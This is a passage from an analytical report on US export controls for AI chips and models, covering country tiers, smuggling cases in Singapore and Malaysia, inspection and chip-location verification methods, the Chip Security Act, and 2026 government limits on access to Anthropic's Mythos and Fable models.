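| Poland | Applies EU export law; has strong reasons to keep technology from Russia | Enforcement score slightly above Norway's | Probably modest for AI chips, but it borders Russia and Belarus | 2 | No license on account of the country |
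| Taiwan | Restricted exports to Huawei and hundreds of other entities in 2025 | Near-perfect score for legislation; otherwise hard to rank | Very high, since it makes most advanced AI chips | 1 | No license on account of the country |
| Singapore | Prosecutes server fraud, but does not promise to enforce other countries' own controls | Fifth-highest enforcement score in the index | High, as a trading and invoicing hub | 2 | License |
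| Malaysia | Introduced a permit rule for AI chips in July 2025 | Strong legislation, but the chip rule is new | High, with a data center boom next to Singapore | 2 | License |
| United Arab Emirates | Made security commitments to Washington | Full marks for legislation | High, as a shipping hub | 2 | License for certain chips, except for approved entities |

On this evidence, Taiwan and Singapore are hard to tell apart. Taiwan has the stronger motive to keep advanced chips from China, whose army is just across the strait and is the most likely to use Chinese AI against it. Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei to its export control list in June 2025 and, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a further 279 entities that September. But this motive did not prevent a serious leak. In October 2024, a Canadian research company found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor,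 and TSMC cut off the Chinese design firm that appeared to have ordered it. BIS responded to the leak by tightening the rules for foundries, and still put Taiwan in tier 1 three months after the discovery.

Not restricting Taiwan was probably sensible, because the weakness was in how a foundry checked its customers, and restricting Taiwanese data centers would have done nothing to fix it. The same reasoning would often apply to Singapore and Malaysia, which BIS did restrict.

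### Malaysia's permit rule and Singapore's fraud case

Malaysia's trade ministry announced on July 14, 2025 that exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would require a permit. Companies also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they knew or had reason to suspect that someone would misuse the goods. The ministry relied on a "catch-all" power in the country's 2010 trade control law that lets officials control goods not on the official list. It said the measure would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

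Malaysia's permit rule shows that the country can act quickly, and it gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a truck full of servers. It came in the same month that an American draft restricting chip sales to Malaysia became public, so it may reflect American pressure as much as Malaysian priorities. The motive hardly matters to an exporter as long as officials enforce the rule, but Albright and colleagues note that many countries with catch-all powers have little experience using them. Better evidence would be the number of permits Malaysia has granted and refused, and what officials did when they found chips without a permit. The rule also covers only chips that move, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting servers that stay in Johor.

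Singapore has more of an enforcement record. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men, two Singaporeans and one Chinese citizen, with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Police had raided 22 places and arrested nine people. K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs and law minister, said the case involved about $390 million worth of servers that Dell and Super Micro had supplied to companies in Singapore. He said the servers probably contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there.

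The police acted on an anonymous tip, and the minister said that Singapore had made its own inquiries. That is better evidence of Singapore's intent than a case brought at Washington's request. The charge was for lying to suppliers, which is a crime in Singapore regardless of what its export law covers. Prosecutors could therefore act without claiming to enforce American rules, but the same charge would be much harder to bring against a seller who knew the real destination and said nothing false.

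When BIS judges how well a foreign government cooperates, it is also partly judging how well American agencies answered that government's questions. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. Both countries are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips.

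### Do prosecutions show weak control or good enforcement?

A smuggling prosecution usually means that someone thought smuggling was worth trying and someone else caught them. The number of cases depends on how much smuggling occurs and how much of it officials detect, and outsiders normally know neither.

In the earlier example, customs officials catch 8,000 chips a year at the busy port and 100 in the quiet country. Judged by seizures, the port's smuggling problem is 80 times as large. The port also stops four times as large a share of the chips smugglers try to move, but five times as many still get through. All three comparisons are correct, so a government could cite whichever suited its case. The United States has prosecuted several groups for smuggling Nvidia chips out of the country, and few people conclude from this that American officials are careless about exports.

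The details of smuggling cases are more informative than the number of cases. If customs officers stop servers before they leave the country, the case is good evidence that the country can detect smuggling. If police make arrests after the servers have left, as in Singapore, the case is evidence that the country failed to stop the shipment but is willing to punish people for smuggling. It also matters who discovered the scheme, because a country that acts only on US tips has shown that it is willing to help, but not that it can find smugglers on its own.

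The *Peddling Peril Index* shows how easily a ranking can misjudge enforcement. It gives a country enforcement points if no person or company there appears on certain American and European sanctions lists. A single entry forfeits those points, on the grounds that someone failed to stop an illegal deal in time. But a country where nobody has looked for smugglers keeps its points. If BIS judged chip enforcement the same way, it would penalize Singapore for the case that Singapore's own police brought.

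A random sample would be more useful. If Singapore opened 500 randomly chosen server shipments each year and published how many had false papers, both governments could track the rate over time without guessing how many smugglers went undetected. A false declaration would then count as information about the port, so officials would have less reason to avoid finding one. Sampling would miss chips that were shipped with valid papers and moved later, so it could not replace checks at the data centers.

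### Who gets trusted, and why

Since BIS has not explained its choices country by country, outsiders have suggested several explanations, and each fits part of the record.

Alliance with the United States is the most obvious evidence. Harithas describes the tier 1 list as long-standing allies, including the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), together with the main chipmaking countries. But most NATO members were outside tier 1, while Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defense treaty with the United States, were in it. The best defense of alliance as an explanation is that old relationships count for more than formal treaties. CoCom, the Cold War export control group, had 16 members besides the United States when it ended in 1994, and 12 of them were in tier 1 three decades later. By comparison, tier 1 included 11 of the 18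 highest-ranked countries other than the United States in the *Peddling Peril Index*. None of the 13 countries that joined the European Union in 2004 or later was in tier 1. U.S. officials have worked with Danish and Italian licensing offices for much longer than with Latvian ones, and that familiarity may be a real reason for confidence, though the preference may also reflect habit.

Alliance explains little about the 2026 list, which includes two designated US allies, Thailand and Brazil.

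Harithas suggests that export control law served as a second, unofficial filter, because the United States wants partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resemble its own. The index supports this up to a point, since 17 of the 18 partners score well, but it doesn't explain why Latvia, in sixth place, was left out while Spain, in 28th, was included. One possible explanation is that the index mostly covers nuclear trade and misses the controls on advanced chips that mattered to BIS. The Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy had all added national controls on advanced technology to the EU's common rules before the diffusion rule appeared. This explanation is reasonable, but BIS could easily have stated the criterion so that countries like Latvia knew which controls to adopt.

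The strength of a country's export-control law is a poor guide to whether it is on the 2026 list. All five named countries rank above Kenya, which is 106th and faces no country-based restriction, and Singapore ranks above Germany. Chinese demand explains the list much better. Garekar notes that before November 2026, data centers in Southeast Asia could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and four of the five named countries are in that region. The fifth is Brazil, where TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has announced a large data center. If Chinese demand was the reason for the list, the worldwide license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers already deals with much of it directly, and the list mainly adds protection against chips physically disappearing.

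Supply-chain leverage is the best explanation for Taiwan's place in tier 1, where it is the only partner outside the index's top 28. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also make chips or chipmaking machines that the United States cannot easily replace. Washington needed their help to restrict sales to China and might have lost it by restricting exports to them. But New Zealand and Ireland have no comparable leverage over the supply of AI chips, so this can explain only some of the tier's membership. Malaysia packages and tests a substantial share of the world's chips, yet got no benefit from it in 2025 or 2026. Defenders of the leverage explanation can reply that packaging is easier to move than TSMC's factories, so Malaysia's leverage was always weaker than its share of the industry suggests.

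Investment played no visible part in the choice of tier 1 countries, but later events in the Gulf are consistent with it playing a role. The Emirates promised to finance American data centers and later joined the group of closest partners. Saudi Arabia also promised very large investments but is still in D:4, so investment alone does not secure a promotion. The Emirates also had better security evidence. They have the index's highest score for legislation and outscore Saudi Arabia on enforcement by 312 to 239. Before the campus deal, G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to win investment from Microsoft.

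Even so, the promotion did not cover every company in the Emirates. For certain chips, BIS still relies on its list of approved entities, and therefore on evidence about individual companies, which officials can inspect and remove from the list. Singapore has asked for something similar. After the November rule appeared, its ministries said they were discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access for Singapore companies".

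## How can anyone check where the chips are and who uses them?

A list of approved companies, such as the one the United Arab Emirates has and Singapore wants, is useful only if someone can check the companies on it. Officials want to know whether the chips are still at their licensed location and who is using them, but almost no method can establish both.

### Visits by officials

End-use checks are the traditional method. BIS posts about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in the early 2020s a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. With help from embassy staff and agents sent from the United States, the officers completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, on everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification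 Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect the agency to remain short of resources even if it gets the money.

The officers also need the host government's consent, which China often withheld or delayed in the 1990s. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage delay. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using license exceptions to supply it. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing its checks, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia was still blocking checks. The policy therefore seems to work on governments that want their companies to keep buying American goods.

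Even an on-site inspection can fail to detect smuggling. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and testing that the machines run. The best test has a running chip prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it.

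Inspectors also have to know how many chips they should find. BIS can add up what exporters have shipped to a buyer, but its general record-keeping rules don't require the buyer to keep a current inventory.

### What 25 inspections would find

Suppose 500 data centers abroad hold controlled chips, and 10 of them (2 percent) have diverted some. BIS inspects 25 of the 500 at random. The chance that it misses all ten offenders is

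(475/500) × (474/499) × … × (466/491) ≈ 0.60

If BIS inspects 25 of 500 sites at random and ten of the 500 are breaking the rules, there is about a 60 percent chance that all ten are among the 475 sites it doesn't visit. BIS therefore has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to inspect 102 sites. If dummy servers fool the inspectors at half of the guilty sites they visit, the chance of finding at least one with 25 visits falls to about 22 percent.

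Each of the ten offenders has only a 5 percent chance of a visit, which may not deter a smuggler who expects a large profit. Repeating the exercise with a new random sample every year would give BIS a 79 percent chance of finding at least one of them within three years.

Better information about where to look helps more. If BIS had evidence that all ten offenders were among 100 particular sites, 25 random visits within that group would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A country list narrows the search only crudely, while shipping records and tips can narrow it to a single building. BIS would still need to choose some visits purely at random, because smugglers can learn what makes a site look suspicious and avoid it.

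### Cheaper substitutes for a visit

Avellar and Grunewald also describe several ways to check on chips without sending an inspector.

| Method | What it can show | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Whether a sample of chips traveled as declared, from invoice to warehouse log | Forged papers; trails that disappear among small resellers | Staff time, though software could do much of the work |
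| Fixed cameras | Whether servers stay in place | Fake video | Secure cameras at every site |
| Live video tours | Whether staff can show a rack or chip that the auditor picks on the spot | Staged rooms or fake video | Staff time on both sides |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip at short notice | Replicas or swapped serial numbers | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies |

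Under a return request, BIS would pick a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A smuggler could substitute another chip only by faking its identity. The owner would lose little, because data centers already replace broken chips. In a group of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American research center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or roughly five chips. Removing a chip is probably harder in Nvidia's newest systems, which pack 72 into one liquid-cooled rack. BIS would also need a register of who owns each chip, which it does not have.

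### Conditions for approved data centers

A government can also set conditions before the chips arrive. BIS did this in supplement no. 10 of the diffusion rule, which applied to data centers seeking validated end user status. AGORA's copy of the supplement describes in detail what American officials wanted from a foreign data center.

The operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

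The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or military of China or another arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The operator had to report investments and loans from such companies, except for stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, if the operator's shares traded mainly in tier 1 countries.

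The rules also required operators to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models on machines that no other organization used, and to restrict any connection through which someone could copy the weights in six months or less. For a one-terabyte model, that means any connection able to carry about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

Twice a year, the operator had to report how many advanced chips it had at each site and any it had lost, sold or moved. It also had to report thefts in transit within 30 days and let BIS inspect its records.

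These conditions would have protected well against burglars, hackers and dishonest employees, but less well against a dishonest owner, who could meet physical requirements such as guards and bricked-up windows as easily as an honest one. The outside assessor certified the site's security, but the operator counted the chips. BIS also asked companies approved in a single country how they would prove that their chips had not left that country. It gave the example of "ping times to nearby secure servers", the method that Congress is now considering.

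### Checking the customers

None of this identifies a customer who logs in from abroad. To meet the November 2026 rule's duty to investigate ownership, a careful seller asks for the names of the customer's owners and directors and checks them against US lists of restricted parties. Commercial services can search company registers for links the customer did not mention. These searches are only as reliable as the registers, and a new front company whose nominee director has no known links to restricted parties will probably pass.

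A seller can also compare a customer's business with what it orders. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips should have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald consider this check weak on its own, because a serious buyer can set up or buy a company with an ordinary reason to need a lot of computing. The seller also has little incentive to look closely, so Avellar and Grunewald propose audits by outsiders accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation exists yet.

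Cloud companies have better evidence in their own usage records. They can calculate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

A customer who runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the diffusion rule's threshold for advanced models.

The November 2026 rule limits Chinese customers to computing capacity equal to about 760 H100s, and a monthly bill may not show whether a customer exceeded that. A charge for 200,000 chip-hours could mean 278 chips running all month or 1,000 chips running for 200 hours. An auditor would need the detailed logs, which customers may regard as trade secrets. The logs also cover only one provider, so a customer can split its work among several. Cloud companies could share information about suspected violations, as banks do about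 suspected fraud for the same reason.

Usage records show how much computing a customer did but little about what the computing was for. Some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an unusual amount of it.

### Timing a chip's replies

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips. GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to time a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Because the message can't travel faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be.

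Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km:

distance ≤ ½ × 10 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The real distance is usually shorter, since cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign the message.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10 ms reply rules out China, even if a smuggler used radio links or hollow fiber, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. But Singapore, peninsular Malaysia and Jakarta are all within 1,000 km of the landmark, so the reply can't be used to identify the country the chip is in, let alone the building.

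Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip's reply would have to arrive within 1.4 ms to rule out China, which would require a landmark in or near the city.

A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is. A chip that answers in 60 ms could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the operator can always add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Honest operators have a reason to keep replies fast, and repeated slow or missing replies are a good reason to send an inspector.

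Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works against systems that estimate a chip's location from typical internet delays, such as those that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. The maximum distance calculated above already assumes a perfectly straight cable, so a regulator that only wants to know whether a chip could be in China should use that instead.

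Using several landmarks makes the result more precise. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports tests that located one of Nvidia's B200 chips to within 44 km and, with 167 landmarks, placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. The difference came mostly from how close the nearest landmarks were to each chip.

Some attacks could defeat the system. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Hackers could also take over a landmark. The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require location checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's paper supporting it, also titled *The Chip Security Act*, concedes that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. This argument is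 persuasive for big data centers but less so for a smuggler with a few dozen servers.

Timing also works only when chips are installed and online. It cannot detect that a chip was stolen from a warehouse until the chip fails to appear on the network, and it cannot show who is using a chip.

The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

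### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later, according to Mulligan's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026. The revision would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. The department could choose among timing checks, site inspections and other methods.

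The Chip Security Act leaves a lot to the department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. The wording she quotes allows the department to make inspections random but doesn't require it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists "company attestations" as another option, but the law would add little if the department accepted a company's word alone.

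The bill now has a good chance of passing. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. Congress had not passed it by December 5.

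Nvidia already has some of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to use it, so smugglers presumably won't. Nvidia has also said it is developing location checks based on reply times.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America. Researchers have built prototypes on H100s, which is further evidence that the method works, as is Google's tracking of the location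 of its own AI chips, reported by two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

Trade associations also want proof that a verification system works at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. A trial in Malaysia and Singapore would probably settle most of the technical questions.

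Another objection is that tracking software could give hackers or the US government a way into the chips. In summer 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia said publicly that its chips had none and should never have any. A location check does not require the ability to switch off a chip or read its data, but it depends on software and keys that the manufacturer must keep secure, so some risk remains. The objection is much stronger against proposals to disable chips remotely.

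*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that, to protect privacy, a future chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and confirm only that it was in a permitted area. Some customers may even want location checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that these checks could help cloud users show that they process data where local law requires.

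Sovereignty is a harder problem. Governments may dislike having machines on their territory report to an American company under American law. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would prove where their chips were, without government tracking, and that operators could choose inspections for sites that stay offline. But inspections by American officials may offend a host government even more. One compromise would be for the host government to help run the landmark servers and keep its own copy of the results, which it could use to challenge an accusation.

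### Could site checks replace country tiers?

If inspectors can visit a data center in Johor without warning, its chips' locations can be checked by their response times to nearby landmark servers, and auditors can see its customer records, officials learn little more about whether its chips will be diverted from knowing that it is in Malaysia. BIS could treat it like a similar site in Frankfurt. Good site checks could do most of what country tiers do against ordinary server smuggling, and do it more fairly.

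The Commerce Department's March 2026 draft included some checks on chips and their users, which varied with the size of the purchase. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that to sell fewer than 1,000 chips without a license, the exporter would have had to monitor them, and the buyer would have had to use software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could have required visits from American officials. But the draft still relied on national promises, because foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would also have needed assurances from their governments.

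The host government decides whether inspectors can enter the country and whether local police will act on what they find. It also controls the company registers that reveal hidden owners. The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* reports that US intelligence officials appear to suspect Singapore's Megaspeed of links to the Chinese government. Inspecting the servers would not reveal such links. Investigators would need bank records, company files and perhaps intelligence, much of which only the Singaporean authorities could legally obtain.

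Site checks cannot replace trust in a government, most clearly when the host state itself could seize the chips. Supplement no. 10 required operators to have procedures to prevent seizure, but private guards cannot hold off an army. A government could take over a data center without moving any servers, so location checks would still show the chips in the right place. It could also order the staff to say nothing. Washington could then refuse to sell the country more chips, but it could not easily recover those already there.

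The risk that a host government will seize the chips grows with the size of the site. A government would gain little by seizing 500 chips from a university, so for small buyers BIS could rely mostly on checks of the site and its owners. For a 5-gigawatt campus like the one in Abu Dhabi, BIS also has to judge what the host government might do in a crisis years from now.

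## How is access to AI models divided by country?

A government that seized a data center would also get any AI models stored there and could send copies abroad within minutes. The United States has tried only once to control AI models by country, in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Access now depends mainly on the companies that make the models, though in 2026 the US government began to intervene in who could use the most capable ones.

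### The 2025 control on model weights

The diffusion rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List, numbered 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the count included later training as well as pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 in later training would therefore have crossed the threshold.

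A company would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, or to pass them to a new user within a foreign country. BIS would have presumed approval for recipients headquartered in tier 1 and denial for everyone else. Unlike chips, weights had no national allocation, so a Polish company could expect a refusal for even one copy of a controlled model. A quantity limit makes little sense for something people can copy so easily. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS thought that evasion through foreign subsidiaries was an even greater risk for weights than for chips.

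Companies headquartered in tier 1 would rarely have had to apply for a license. Under a license exception, they could have received controlled weights anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, provided that they stored them in a facility that met three of the security conditions for approved data centers. BIS gave companies a year to meet those conditions. An American cloud company could have stored a controlled model in Warsaw and sold Polish customers access to it, even though a Polish cloud company in the same city could not have obtained a copy.

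Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The BIS rule exempted permanent employees of tier 1 companies, so an Indian engineer at an American AI company could have worked on the model weights without a license.

The control extended to models trained abroad, because BIS treated a data center as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. If the data center's chips were subject to US export law, the weights produced there were too, as were any later modified versions. Suppose a Polish company had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Warsaw. According to the text preserved by AGORA, it could have used the license exception to send the weights to a German company. But it would have needed a US license, which BIS would normally refuse, to give them to another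 Polish company or to its own subsidiary in Prague.

Gibson Dunn called the scope of this provision "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would know about the American claim or submit to it. BIS had one practical way to enforce it, through cloud companies. It warned them that helping a customer from outside tier 1 train such a model carried a substantial risk of an illegal export, and told them to ask whether the customer planned to send the model abroad.

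Two kinds of model were exempt: any model whose developer had published the weights, and any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though above the basic threshold. Every improvement in open models, including Chinese ones, could therefore have released some American closed models from control.

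This was sensible in principle, since restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But the exemption compared operations instead of the models. In the same example, a very efficient developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model far better than the open one and been exempt, while a less efficient developer that used 4 × 10^26 on a worse model would have needed a license.

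### What applies to weights now

BIS never enforced the weights control, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091. Closed weights now have no entry of their own, but the general restrictions in the export regulations still apply to them, including those on embargoed countries, listed companies, and certain military and weapons uses. Published weights mostly fall outside the regulations.

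A developer would therefore probably not need a license to send closed weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai, although a seller would need one to ship that company a single H100 chip. This difference has less practical effect because the leading developers treat their weights as their most valuable secret and do not want to send them to competitors. The Commerce Department can also require a license for a particular product by writing to the company that makes it, and in June 2026 it did so for two AI models.

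### The companies' own country lists

Most people use closed models over the internet. US export law has mostly not restricted this access, so the companies decide which countries to serve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI publish lists of supported countries, and Google publishes one for developers who use its Gemini models. All three lists have excluded mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and included most other countries, among them all five that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026.

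A Chinese company can get around a list of unsupported countries by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore, a weakness shared by chip controls based only on destination. In September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that its restrictions would also cover companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries. It argued that such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services at home, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models.

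OpenAI and Google had no comparable public rule at the time. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China, told AFP that the rule was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. OpenAI had concentrated on location. In July 2024 it began blocking traffic to its developer service from unsupported countries, but Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China from data centers outside the country. Google has directed developers in countries not on its Gemini list to its cloud platform, which has separate terms. A company's country list may therefore not cover every way of buying its models.

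Anthropic's rule resembles the headquarters test for chips, but the two systems divide buyers differently.

| Buyer | Advanced chips | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur | License | Available |
| German company, 40 percent Chinese-owned | No license on account of the country | Available, unless the Chinese owner controls it in some other way |
| Wholly owned Chinese subsidiary in Frankfurt | License, with refusal expected | Not available |
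| Chinese company in Shanghai | License, with case-by-case review up to the H200 | Not available |

Anthropic has good reason to treat Malaysia better than BIS does. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the model on its own machines and can close an account at any time, so it depends less on careful checks by Malaysian customs. Its main difficulty is identifying its customers. Someone in China can hide their location or buy access from a reseller, and front companies are as much of a problem as they are in chip rental.

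### Who received Claude Mythos?

These lists covered ordinary commercial models. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access so that they could repair their own software first.

Anthropic chose the first partners, but in late April the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 organizations because of concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the administration and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair relations after a dispute over military use of the company's models.

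Five weeks later the administration accepted a larger expansion. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced on June 2 that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the government and others. Capital Brief, an Australian news site, relayed a *Financial Times* report that named 15 countries:

- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the four Five Eyes partners of the United States
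- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
- India, Japan and South Korea.

The report also named NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, and the American company Okta.

Thirteen of these countries were in tier 1 of the diffusion rule. The other two, Switzerland and India, were in tier 2, but all 15 are in BIS's closest group, A:5. Five tier 1 partners are missing: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Taiwan. Anthropic did not publish its own list, so some of these five may also have had access.

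Japan's case is the clearest example of how a government got access. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japanese Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama on May 12 that access would come within two weeks. Access came after three weeks. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), the minister thanked Bessent for keeping a commitment between the two countries and said they had agreed to coordinate the timing of the announcement. She called Anthropic a private company in principle, "even if the government is taking a leading role".

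Anthropic ran the program and signed the contracts, but a foreign government that wanted access had good reason to negotiate with the US Treasury. Other governments had no published rules for applying. Japan had an unusually strong case because its banks make so many instant transactions with American banks that a successful attack on the Japanese banks could quickly affect the United States.

An organization's need for the model also seems to have counted for more than need does in chip licensing. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, and each new partner had to meet its security requirements. An agency that licenses chips asks how likely they are to leak, but Anthropic also had to ask how much harm might follow if an organization did not have Mythos. By that reasoning, a power company in a less trusted country could have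 a strong claim to access, since hackers who broke into its software might use the same flaw in the United States.

More people probably had access than one would guess from the number of partners. Katayama said that hardly any company could do all the testing itself, so the banks' outside software suppliers would also be involved. Checking a bank therefore means checking its contractors, and one can learn little about them from the country where the bank is based.

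### The June cutoff

On June 12, ten days after the expansion, the government cut off every foreign user of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners. It had released Fable 5, a related model, to the public a few days earlier, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic to require a license for sending either model abroad or providing it to any foreigner in the United States. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) responds that the company had seen only one technique, which exposed minor, already known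 flaws that other public models could also find.

The order treated allies and rivals alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British officials lost access on the same terms as anyone in Russia. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the 2025 control on model weights would have exempted. Anthropic said the order applied to all foreign access, including use over the internet. BIS had long held that such use was not an export.

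Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to comply. It had little practical choice, because a company can usually tell which country a customer is logging in from but not the customer's nationality. An American bank with one Canadian analyst would have had to keep that analyst from using the models.

The government then restored access in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). There were more than 100, all American according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).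 In the meantime, Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

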